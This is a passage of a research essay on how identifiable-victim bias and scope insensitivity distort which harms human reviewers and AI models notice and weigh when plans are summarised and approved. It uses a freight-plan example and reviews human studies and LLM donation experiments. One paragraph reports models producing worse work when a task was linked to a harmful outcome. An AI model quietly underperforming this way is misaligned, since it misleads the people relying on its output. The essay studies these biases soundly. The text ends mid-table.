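In a later experiment, 69 hospital doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines along with the option of no vaccine. Every vaccine was better than nothing on average, but each caused some reactions that were twice as bad as flu. "No vaccine" came near the bottom in every version, with an average rank between 7.5 and 8.8 out of 10, and its rank did not differ reliably between people choosing for one patient and people choosing for 1,000. Yet undergraduates who had ranked the options for one patient predicted that vaccination would look better for 1,000. People's forecasts of their own judgments were wrong here, so asking reviewers whether they would treat a named victim differently is a poor substitute for testing them.

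One explanation for the missing gap is that people won't offset one patient's loss with another's gain. Someone who takes 100 bets, each with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, can subtract the losses from the winnings, and people accept such a series more readily than a single bet. But a patient who loses two years of life gets nothing back when a stranger gains ten. On this account, people decide for one patient and then apply the decision to everybody. This shortcut is harmless when every patient faces the same odds, but with the freight plan it would lead reviewers to miss the exhaust deaths, which appear only when someone multiplies a tiny risk by 4 million residents.

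Another early result, from Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, suggested that doctors are less likely to choose a treatment when offered two instead of one. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* describes a randomized trial whose results challenge that finding. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to see alternatives beside a plan.

### Victims of approval and victims of delay

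A drug regulator can cause deaths by approving a dangerous drug or by delaying a good one, but the public usually sees only the victims of the dangerous drug. A patient who dies of a side effect can be identified, and the family may sue. When a patient dies because a better drug came two years late, the family can seldom find out that the delay was the cause. Economists have long suspected that regulators therefore guard more carefully against bad approvals than against delay.

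Stories from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fit the suspicion. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Henry Miller led the team that reviewed the first genetically engineered insulin. Miller says the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two years, but that a supervisor refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The supervisor was worried about blame, which is different from caring more about one group of patients.

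In 1985 the economist Dale Gieringer estimated that American delay in approving drugs led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while American caution saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. Congress later let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the extra speed had gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in those years and later withdrawn had lost them at most 56,000. If that is right, the old pace was too slow. But the agency may have been slow because it was short of staff or wanted more data, and neither calculation can show how its officials weighed one death against another.

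In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict drug trials should be if regulators gave equal weight to patients harmed by bad approvals and patients harmed by wrongful rejections. Regulators usually want a trial that would pass an ineffective drug no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, the error rate that minimised total harm was far higher, between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual limit was too lax. If officials simply cared more about the victims of bad approvals, their limit would have been too strict for nearly every disease. Because it was too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, it looks more like a convention that nobody adjusted to the illness.

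Gieringer's estimate no longer describes the FDA, and other evidence also counts against the picture of a timid agency. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines had safety problems more often than other drugs, so some approvals were probably too hasty. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that the median review of new drugs between 2001 and 2010 took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European agency and 393 in Canada.

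### Clean-ups for people who might move in

*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), by W. Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton, examined decisions at 130 sites in Superfund, the American federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. It found that officials did not distinguish between risks to people who lived near the waste and risks to people who might one day live there. The target risk levels that officials chose depended largely on political factors and on two biases, anchoring (staying too close to a starting number) and the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind).

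The result was very expensive protection for very few people. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* summarises Hamilton and Viscusi's work on a sample of 150 sites. Only 14 of the sites had residents. At half of them, the total risk came to less than a tenth of one cancer case. At 101 of the 145 sites where a clean-up would prevent any cancer, it would cost more than $100 million per case prevented.

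The officials were partly following orders, so this can't all be blamed on a weakness for vivid victims. In 1986 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, to pursue permanent remedies and strict standards. According to the Independent Institute's review of Hamilton and Viscusi's book, the Superfund laws also make the EPA base its decisions on the risk to an individual. Suppose 50 people near one site each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of cancer, and 200,000 people near another each face a risk of 1 in 100,000. The expected number of cancers is 0.05 at the first site and 2 at the second. A rule based on individual risk sends the money to the first site, although cleaning up the second would prevent 40 times as many cancers.

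Frick judges a policy by the strongest complaint any one person has. He could defend that rule when the 50 people exist, but he would have more trouble defending it for residents nobody has met. The officials' record shows no general preference for identified victims, because they spent heavily on a hypothetical person at high risk and little on real crowds at low risk.

The same rule would allow the freight plan's exhaust. The EPA generally does not require a clean-up where a person's lifetime risk of cancer is below 1 in 10,000. A resident who breathes the exhaust for 70 years has a risk of about 1 in 29,000, but the exhaust would kill about 140 people over that time.

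### Four steps between a harm and a decision

A harm affects a reviewer's decision only if the agent lists it in the summary. The reviewer then has to read that line, still have it in mind when deciding, and give it some weight.

Losses compound across the steps. If a harm has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, it reaches the decision 41 per cent of the time. Making one step perfect raises that only to 51 per cent.

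The three summaries in the table are invented, as is the name Maria Keller for the resident by the depot. Every sentence in the summaries is true of the freight plan. They show how each of the plan's harms could be left out, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

| What the agent writes about harm | Which harm the reviewer loses |
|---|---|
| "Expect about three deaths in the first year and two a year after that. Journeys will take three minutes longer each day." | The resident, who has become part of a total |
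| "Maria Keller, who lives beside the depot, will almost certainly die. Journeys will take three minutes longer each day. Each resident's yearly risk from exhaust will rise by 0.00005 percentage points." | The exhaust deaths, which look like zero |
| "Maria Keller, who lives beside the depot, will almost certainly die. Exhaust will kill about two people a year. Effects on traffic will be minor." | The lost time, about 8,300 person-years a year |

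Someone who reads the first summary knows the right number of deaths but can't tell that one of the dead will almost certainly be a particular person. That matters a great deal to a follower of Frick, but hardly at all to a utilitarian. It also matters in practice, because the city could warn Maria Keller or pay for her to move, and a reviewer who doesn't know she exists won't suggest either.

In the second summary, the agent lists the exhaust and gives the correct figure, but the reviewer misses the harm when reading it. To get from that figure to two deaths a year, a reviewer has to convert 0.00005% to 1 in 2 million and multiply by a population that the summary leaves out.

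In the third, the agent has judged the delay on the reviewer's behalf. "Minor" fairly describes three minutes, but not 73 million hours a year. Reviewers are more likely to think of the delay themselves, since anyone who drives knows how extra lorries affect traffic. People can't feel a 1-in-2-million risk, so a reviewer is unlikely to think of the exhaust if the summary leaves it out.

Forgetting is harder to illustrate with a text, because it depends on what else the reviewer has read. After a page about a depot, someone may remember Maria Keller and the saving on freight but not the three minutes. The group-size insensitivity seen in the Munich games would affect the last step, weight, if reviewers behave as those students did. The agent's own biases could also determine what it lists.

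### Which harms people list

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked 251 students at two European universities to identify harms that a biased AI system might cause, which resembles the work of writing or checking a summary. Most of the students studied computer science or similar subjects, and all attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm first. They read short scenarios in which the system diagnosed disease or screened job applicants. For each one, they picked the harms it might do to one party, such as a patient, the system's developer or the hospital, from a list that included lost opportunities, worse health and extra work. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

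Two of the researchers' rules matter for dispersed harms. Each respondent could name at most two harms, because the researchers wanted only the most salient ones and a manageable task. For the main results, they kept the harms that at least half of the respondents had named. If no harm reached half, they kept the one with the most votes and any that came close to it.

If each reviewer can choose only two harms, the percentages for all the harms add up to at most 200, so no more than four harms can reach 50 per cent. A harm that everybody thinks is the third most important gets no votes. In the freight plan, if 16 reviewers all put Maria Keller first and the exhaust deaths second, none of them would record traffic, even if they had all noticed it.

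The majority rule also makes the results depend partly on chance. Each scenario drew about 16 responses. If 40 per cent of all students would name a certain harm, at least half of a panel of 16 would name it about 28 per cent of the time.

Tantalaki and colleagues knew that their main results were narrow, so they also published a count for every harm anyone had named. They then tested which harms people linked to one kind of bias more often than chance would predict, which restored some minority answers that the majority rule had dropped. For example, the test restored the answer that patients would face extra work if a hospital used a diagnostic system in a setting its designers hadn't intended, which only 16 per cent of people had given. Neither the full counts nor the test can recover a harm that everyone ranked third.

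Reviewers also cannot recover a harm that was never on the checklist. The classification that the researchers started from has a category for harms to the social system, such as entrenched inequality and damage to the environment. They left it out because such harms are diffuse and hard to trace to a particular design decision, which was reasonable for a study of where harms come from. But lorry exhaust belongs in that category, and a team that drew up its checklist in the same way would leave out the exhaust before anybody looked at the plan.

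The study is limited evidence about reviewers. The students did not approve any plans, and some picked violence for scenarios that contained none. Each question was about a single party, so no student had to compare one person's loss with a city's.

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models which wrong answers from a chatbot would do the most damage. Judges saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where a mistake would have the greatest and the least consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for how consequential a mistake would be on each of 15,000 questions. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2. To check the models' judgments, 25 graduate students ranked 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The correlation between the human and model rankings was 0.71, which means that they share about half of their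 variation. The rankings also agreed within each source of questions, so the correlation wasn't only due to both rating medical questions above trivia.

So models and people roughly agree about which mistakes are serious. But all the judges were told to imagine one ordinary adult who relies on the wrong answer, so a mistake that reaches ten million users counts the same on this scale as a mistake that reaches one. Judged this way, the freight plan would cause an ordinary resident a three-minute delay and a risk too small to notice. An agent that ranked harms like this would put Maria Keller first and might never consider the exhaust.

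Lei and colleagues also tried telling four models to consider the risk of a question before answering it. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with heavier penalties for more serious mistakes. Two models improved by 0.14 and 0.10, and the other two by about 0.01 or less. Reminding the models that they could decline to answer helped all four. These models were answering questions, not summarising plans, but the result gives reason to doubt that telling an agent to "consider the consequences" works reliably.

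People also judge some kinds of danger as more harmful than others. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Requests that involved danger to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those that involved psychological or social harm got lower ones after adjustment for their other features. Together, the features of a request accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Extra deaths from heart disease and lost time in traffic are closer to the kinds of harm that got lower ratings, though deaths are physical.

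Li and colleagues found the most disagreement over requests in the middle and upper-middle of the scale. This is a problem when several reviewers' opinions are summarised by majority vote, because the vote is most likely to discard the harms they disagree about.

### How quickly people approve

Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves a 300-word summary after 20 seconds has probably read about a quarter of it and can't have weighed the rest.

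Figures from coding agents suggest that approval can become routine. Anthropic's Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic reported in early 2026 that they approve 93 per cent of these requests. It had also found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they weren't simply careless.

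A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are missing harms. Suppose 1 of 100 requests is harmful. A user who refuses it and six harmless ones approves 93 per cent of requests, and so does a user who refuses seven harmless requests and approves the harmful one. The share of harmful requests that people catch is the relevant measure, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which requests were harmful. Approving a file edit is also a much smaller decision than approving a city's freight plan.

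### An experiment on plan approval

None of the studies above tested whether people's approval of a plan depends on whether its victim is identified or on how widely its harm is spread. An experiment could test this at modest cost.

Each participant would review 20 plans from an AI agent, one at a time and at their own pace, and approve, change or reject each one. Nineteen would be routine, and one, somewhere in the second half, would contain a single sentence about a harm. The researchers would randomly choose which version of the sentence each person saw, and a control group would see the plan without it.

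| Sentence in the summary | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|
| "Maria Keller, who lives beside the depot, will die." | – |
| "One of the 20 people who live beside the depot has a condition that will make the exhaust fatal. Nobody knows who." | The reader no longer knows who will die |
| "One of the city's 4 million residents has a condition that will make the exhaust fatal. Nobody knows who." | Many more people might be the victim |
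| "The exhaust will kill one of the city's 4 million residents, at random." | Chance has yet to pick the victim |
| "Every resident of the city will lose five minutes, once." | The loss is certain, tiny and shared by everyone |

The first four versions involve exactly one death. In the last, the city loses 20 million minutes, or about 38 years, which is roughly what a person in middle age loses by dying. A utilitarian would object about equally to all five. Frick would object most to the first and very little to the last three. Given what the reader knows, every resident has the same chance of death in the third and fourth versions, so comparing responses to them would show whether it matters that the victim is already determined. Small and Loewenstein raised the same question with their bag of numbers.

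Approval rates alone wouldn't show at which step a harm dropped out of a reviewer's consideration, so the researchers would need a measure for each step. The time spent on the page gives an upper limit on how much a person read. After the last plan, participants would write down every harm they could remember from the test plan, without a menu or a limit of two. They would then estimate how many deaths the plan would cause, see the sentence again by itself, and decide again.

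Someone who remembers the sentence, gives the right number and still approves has given the harm little weight. Someone who can't remember it and then changes the decision had probably missed or forgotten it. Some people will stick to their first answer to look consistent, so a separate group could see the sentence in its own box from the start. If that group approves the plan as often as the others, people aren't approving it because they missed the sentence.

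Each person should see only one test plan, because a second would turn the task into a joint evaluation. This requires a larger sample. To detect a fall in approval from 60 to 50 per cent with 80 per cent power, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 2,300 for the five versions and the control. Few studies could recruit that many planning officers, so it would be sensible to run the experiment online first and then repeat the two or three most informative versions with people who approve plans at work.

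The results would be more useful if the study raised the number of deaths from 1 to 100 in two separate ways, by increasing each resident's risk and by extending the plan to 100 cities. On Frick's view only the increase in each resident's risk matters, so reviewers who respond to both are adding up deaths across people.

The other addition is real money, because the deaths in an experiment are hypothetical and reviewers may take them less seriously. Approving a plan could earn the reviewer a small bonus and take either $2 from one other participant or one cent from each of 200. The total loss is $2 either way.

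## The same effects in AI models that write or check plans

A language model often writes the summary that a reviewer reads, and a second model may check the plan before anyone sees it. If the first model gives a named resident, Maria Keller, far more weight than anonymous deaths from exhaust, its summary might open with her and leave out those deaths.

### Sixteen models and a $5 gift

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 models from nine companies for this kind of weighting, using ten experiments that produced 51,955 usable answers in March and April 2026. Most of the experiments copy the Rokia studies. The model reads that it has earned $5 for a survey and may give some of it to charity. It then reads about either a named child, such as Rokia, or food shortages that affect millions, and picks a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5 to give. Raiyan ran each prompt repeatedly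 at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

In the basic experiment, the named children received an average of $4.06 and the millions received $3.79, a d of 0.22. The models varied widely. The table shows ten of them, with d at each temperature in the last two columns.

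| Model | Named child | Millions | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | – (always $5 and $3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, untuned | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | – | 0.41 |
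| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

According to Raiyan's tests, eight of the 16 models gave reliably more to the named child, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1 gave reliably more to the millions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small LLaMA model gave $5 to everyone.

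The results at both ends of the range are uncertain. Kimi K2.5's figure rests on 35 answers. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at temperature zero and the millions at 0.7, and GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. The person who sets up an agent chooses its temperature, and the reviewer usually doesn't know the setting.

The other models' figures are also less certain than the number of answers suggests, because most of the answers are repeats. Raiyan used five versions of each text. Apart from three models with fewer usable answers, every model's average at either temperature is a multiple of 20 cents, as it would be if the model gave each text the same answer on every run. The published effect sizes also fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6's d of −0.68 at temperature zero is exactly what results if the model gave $2 to one of the five named children and $3 in every other case. With only five texts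 on each side, d has a margin of error of more than 1, so the study can't show the direction of the effect in most individual models.

The size of the pooled effect is also uncertain. When Raiyan splits the same 3,726 answers by temperature, d is 0.24 for the 876 answers at 0 and 0.10 for the 2,850 at 0.7, and every average gift is below $3.65. Raiyan weights each model equally when pooling, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The direction of the effect is better established, because the pooled answers favoured the named child at both temperatures in all seven experiments that compared a named child with statistics.

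Raiyan describes 0.22 as about twice the human effect, using the 0.10 from Lee and Feeley's review. The comparison means little, since the preregistered retest that Raiyan also cites found no effect in people. Models may show the effect because they have read about it. When asked, they could describe it in 94.5 per cent of cases. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt told the model to answer as a participant in a behavioural economics study would. A model that had learned how donors responded to Rokia's letter in 2007 could have reproduced that result.

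Companies have released newer models since April, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which began reaching users in July according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Raiyan warns that the figures may not hold for later versions.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows requests. Raiyan argues that it strengthens the effect, based mainly on LLaMA 3 70B, whose effect size (d) was 0.47 before tuning and 1.38 after it.

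Tuning changed the dollar gap very little. The untuned model gave 86 cents more to the named child than to the millions, and the tuned model gave 99 cents more. The effect size, d, nearly tripled because it divides the gap by the variation in the answers. The tuned model's answers varied much less, partly because it gave every named child the $5 maximum. Such a limit can hide how much more a model would have given, but it can also inflate d by removing variation. Leaving out the two models that always gave $5 raises the pooled d to 0.27.

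Raiyan treats the comparison as suggestive because the two versions of LLaMA may also differ in their training data and in how well they follow an answer format.

### Why reasoning raised the effect

Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers to math and logic problems. Raiyan expected it to reduce gifts to the named child, as deliberate thought had in the original Rokia studies. The table shows the results for four versions of the prompt.

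| Instruction before answering | Named child | Millions | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the donation's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel and what they suffer | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan's explanation is that a model writes one word after another, choosing each one to fit the text so far. If the text begins with a suffering child, each step of reasoning adds another sympathetic sentence and makes a large gift a more natural conclusion. Raiyan did not check this against the models' written reasoning.

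The answer format casts doubt on the explanation that sympathy built up as the models reasoned. The prompt told models to think before answering, but also to respond in a fixed layout, with the donation on the first line and a brief explanation on the last. A model that obeyed would have named its sum before writing any reasoning, though some models reason privately first. If a model did not, its donation may have changed because of the instruction's wording instead.

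The ordinary step-by-step instruction also mentioned "how many people could be helped" and the most effective use of the money. A model could have followed it without emotion and concluded that $5 makes a visible difference to one girl but not to 11 million people. Both accounts predict the results in the table: higher gifts to the named child and no change for the millions.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. Without any reasoning instruction, the gap between the named child and the millions was 17 cents in this experiment, but 36 cents with a nearly identical prompt in the experiment on teaching models about the effect. Step-by-step reasoning produced a gap of 42 cents, which is much larger than 17 but only slightly larger than 36.

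Telling the models to consider lives saved per dollar closed the gap by raising gifts to the millions by 40 cents and gifts to the named child by 15 cents. This made the models more generous overall, unlike the lesson in the original human study. However, the instruction nearly specifies the answer, so the result mainly shows that models can follow it.

Evidence from consumer choices also suggests that reasoning doesn't reliably make models steadier. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests whether a cue about pleasure or usefulness changes which product a model picks. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned first were consistently less affected. One of the cues produced a human-like shift in all four Qwen models only when they reasoned.

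### Lessons, moods and side-by-side choices

Teaching the models about the identifiable victim effect widened the gap. Gifts to the named child did not change, while gifts to the millions fell by 18 cents. In the original human study, the lesson instead reduced gifts to the named child, Rokia. When the models were told outright that favouring identifiable victims is irrational and that they should put money where it does the most good, the effect remained at d = 0.27. After two neutral descriptions of the effect, it was 0.35 and 0.30, and the differences between the three were not reliable.

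Doing an unrelated task first had a larger effect. Models gave the named child $3.35 after naming the feelings evoked by words such as "baby" and "home", and $2.84 after solving arithmetic problems. Gifts to the millions barely changed. An agent that reads a resident's emotional letter before drafting a summary might be affected similarly, though Raiyan tested only short exercises.

Raiyan reports that showing both causes together halved the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. That figure compares gifts to the combined appeal with gifts to the named child alone, so it doesn't measure how models choose between the two. When models had to divide $5, they gave $2.47 to Rokia, the named child, and $1.28 to a general fund for the millions, and kept $1.31. Rokia received about two thirds of the money they gave. Placing a resident's death beside a citywide risk may therefore not be enough to make a model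 weigh them evenly.

### One child, eight children or 3 million

Gifts fell as the number of hungry children rose, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but it is compassion fade in the sense used here because the total gift fell. The fall is small for such a range, with an exponent of about −0.02 in the formula v(N) = N^β. The number of victims explained only 6 per cent of the variation in gifts, and none of it in Granite and Qwen3. Telling the models that 100,000 children would fill a football stadium raised gifts somewhat at that scale, but the downward trend remained.

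The single child in this experiment was a six-year-old named Amara, while the larger groups were unnamed, so part of the fall may come from losing a named victim. A donor with $5 can also reasonably respond the same way to any number of victims, because $5 buys the same amount of food whether one child or 3 million are hungry. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model assessing a plan, because the number of deaths is part of the harm it should report.

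Another experiment described one child or eight, with more or less detail about each. Full life stories raised the models' gifts from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child and from $3.13 to $3.59 for eight, whereas the singularity effect would have raised gifts only for the single child. With full stories, the models gave as much for eight children as for one, as people did in the large human retest. The models' distress ratings predicted gifts better than their sympathy ratings, but the models chose an amount before rating their feelings, a weakness shared with Kogut and Ritov's second study.

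More detail did not steadily increase gifts either. Adding an age to "a child" raised them by 38 cents, but adding sex, name and home town then lowered them to $3.27. A full life story brought them back up to $3.62.

The largest gaps came from an experiment that placed the children in the United States, Moldova or Mali, with an effect size (d) of 1.26 for American children and 0.99 for Malian children. But the named child's life was in danger in all three countries, while some of the statistics concerned poverty or poor access to healthcare. The models may therefore have been responding to the severity of the harm. A summary can create the same imbalance by describing one victim's fate in full and calling everyone else "affected".

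### From a gift to a list of harms

Raiyan's experiments did not require models to list a plan's harms. A model could give $5 to Rokia and nothing to the millions, and still report both accurately in a summary. Another might divide the money evenly but leave the harm from the exhaust out of its summary because the calculation was on the last page of a long document.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. It also reports that models did worse work when a prompt linked the task to a harmful outcome. Their output won 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work written without that link, and 29.9 per cent when the task was writing grant abstracts. If this carries over to planning, a model that recognises a plan as harmful might write a worse summary of it.

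*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested how models respond to size, using money instead of victims. It asked models how it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12. When nine tuned models judged each sum alone, their ratings rose with the sum to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of the models rated all the sums in a single prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. At an exponent of 0.2, a loss 100 times as large is rated only about 2.5 times as bad, compared with about 79 times as bad at 0.95.

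If models treat deaths as they treat money, a model that scores the harms in a plan should see them all in one prompt, so that it can compare 2 deaths with 200 on the same scale. This might not help it compare a named person with a fund for millions, as the division of the $5 showed. The ratings also predicted decisions poorly, because most of the models followed expected value closely when choosing between gambles.

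Models that check plans may respond strongly to how a harm is described. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when a scenario about banning a social media user spelled out the severe harm at stake, people changed their view moderately, while some large commercial models reversed their judgment completely. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" also produced complete reversals in GPT-4 and Claude models. A checker might therefore reject a plan whose summary describes the exhaust deaths and pass the same plan if the summary gives only a percentage.

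A model may recognise a harm and still not change what it does. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as severe, but many still put the operational goal first. The scenarios varied in severity but not in the number of victims. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counted expected civilian casualties in simulated military decisions. LLaMA 3.1 accepted the most casualties and Gemini 2.5 generally the fewest, with GPT-4o in between. Two cities using different models could therefore get different plans for the same problem.

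A second model could also look for lopsided summaries. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find passages in news stories that bias readers, includes the identifiable victim effect. Its definition covers stories about a named person that leave out or play down the totals, but not personal stories that come with statistics. A checker using that rule might not flag the invented summary that names Maria Keller, because it also gives the exhaust risk as 0.00005 percentage points.

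### What developers write about breadth of harm

Developers can also tell a model directly how much the number of victims should matter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. According to an unofficial copy, Claude should weigh how many people a harm affects, along with its probability, severity and reversibility, and harms across a whole society are generally worse than contained ones.

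That guidance supports giving weight to the exhaust and the traffic, but it doesn't set how much the number of people affected should count against the severity of the harm. Both a utilitarian and someone who agreed with Scanlon that small losses can't outweigh a death could accept it. The guidance also concerns how Claude should weigh a harm, and a model can weigh a harm correctly and still leave it out of a summary.

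The closest rule in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidance on how its models should behave, tells them to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. The rule covers the residents of a city, who are non-users, but its examples are things like purchases, emails and deleted files, which mostly affect the person giving the instructions. Another rule tells models to ignore irrelevant details, so that the same mathematical proof gets the same mark whether Mike or Maria wrote it. By analogy, a death shouldn't count for more because a summary names the victim, although OpenAI's concern in that rule is discrimination. The company says its released models do not yet fully reflect the document.

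OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that models should pursue on their own. An agent following this would leave the trade-off between cheaper freight and two deaths a year to the people it works for, who can make it only if the agent tells them about the deaths. The changes OpenAI listed in its August 2026 update to the Model Spec mainly concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do, not the number of people harmed.

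OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does set numerical thresholds, but as company policy, not as an instruction to models. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and notes that other safety work covers smaller harms. At two deaths a year, the exhaust would take 1,000 years to kill 2,000 people, and at $10 per lost hour, the traffic would take about 270 years to cost $200 billion.

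## Ways of presenting harms that change the judgment

A developer's rules may lead a model to weigh every harm properly, but the reviewer judges only the harms described in the summary. Teaching reviewers about their biases looks unpromising, because in the original Rokia study such teaching reduced donations to the girl without increasing donations to the millions in need. Researchers have also tried changing what people see before they decide, or which question they answer first. They tested these remedies on donors and survey respondents, not on people who approve plans professionally.

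### Judging options side by side

Kogut and Ritov expected comparison to remove the advantage of a single child. In their companion paper, 185 students who had just earned 20 shekels could give some of it to sick children. Some students read about one child, some about a group of seven, and the rest about both on the same page. Of those who saw both, half could split a gift as they liked and half could give to only one of the two. The researchers had cut the single child out of the group photograph. Otherwise a gift to the group would have helped that child too, and choosing the child alone would have been an obvious mistake. These are the average gifts, in shekels:

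| What students saw | To the one child | To the seven | Both together | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 9.50 | – | – | 16% |
| Seven children | – | 5.60 | – | 37% |
| Both, free to split | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 | 39% |
| Both, one gift only | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 | 34% |

Students who could split their gift treated the child and the group much alike, and 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave the same to each. The preference reversed, in favor of the group, only when students had to pick one. Kogut and Ritov write that 43 of the 62 chose the group and 19 the child. These counts add up to all 62 students, which seems inconsistent with a third having given nothing. The percentages in their results imply that about 28 chose the group and 14 the child, still two to one.

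When people saw the single child and the seven children side by side, they gave less to the single child and no more to the seven than when they saw each alone, so total giving fell. If reviewers' objections work the same way, a side-by-side summary might make them object less to Maria Keller's death rather than more to the exhaust.

The large retest of one child against eight found no advantage for the single child, so the first two rows may exaggerate the advantage that comparison has to overcome. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) avoids that problem. It is a bigger study, with ten experiments in which 9,187 people judged medical projects. Two of the experiments compared one identified patient with three unidentified ones. People who saw a single project rated the two about equally, at 80 each out of 100 for children with cancer, and at 56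 and 60 for adults with Covid. People who saw both rated the three patients far higher, at 87 against 63 for the children and 77 against 49 for the adults. When they had to choose, about 87 per cent chose the three.

Comparing projects led people to take numbers into account, but it also brought out preferences that separate ratings had not shown. People who saw one project at a time rated treating six patients now about the same as treating six in a year (73 and 70). Side by side, the ratings were 81 and 58, and 80 per cent preferred treating four patients now to treating six a year later. Maria Keller would die soon and most of the exhaust victims would die years from now, so a table that dates the deaths could lead a reviewer to discount the later ones. When the numbers were equal, most people also chose identified patients over unidentified ones.

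In Erlandsson's experiments on proportions, people favoured treating a larger share of those in need, whether they judged one project alone or chose between projects. Every description gave both that share and the number of patients treated. People who saw one project rated treating 6 of 6 patients at 79 and treating 6 of 100 at 44, and in a direct choice 84 per cent chose 6 of 6. Printing a count next to a percentage does not ensure that people judge by the count.

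Participants in these experiments had to repeat the details of a project before they judged it, and Erlandsson dropped the 8 per cent who failed. The results therefore show how much weight people give to a harm they have noticed, but not whether a table helps them notice it.

People can compare options without seeing them side by side. Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021), in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, showed 1,348 people a series of appeals for groups of 1, 2, 5, 7 and 12. People gave more to the larger groups, whether the appeals came in ascending or random order and whether or not they saw an overview first. A reviewer who handles many plans a day might benefit from comparison in the same way, provided that every plan states its harms in the same units. However, the largest group was far smaller than 4 million, and the study did not test a fixed harm spread across more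 people.

### Valuing one person before the group

In unit asking, a charity that wants help for 20 children first asks people what they would give to one of them, and then what they would give to all 20. Hsee and others reported in 2013 that this raised gifts, apparently because people who had named an amount for one child felt they should offer more for 20. A study using animals instead of children also reported higher gifts, but in 2023 Maier, Caviola and others found no consistent effect.

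Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023), in *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, tested unit asking on a task closer to a reviewer's job. Their 3,442 American participants imagined setting policy for an aid organisation and rated a project that would fly medicine to villagers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with schistosomiasis, a disease that people catch from contaminated water. The score, from 0 to 100, averaged their answers on how important the project was, how high a priority it was, and how worthy of funding it was.

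| Who the project would help | Rated the project without unit asking | Rated a smaller project first | Rated one member of the group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 child and 3 adults (Study 1) | 71.9 | 67.1 | – |
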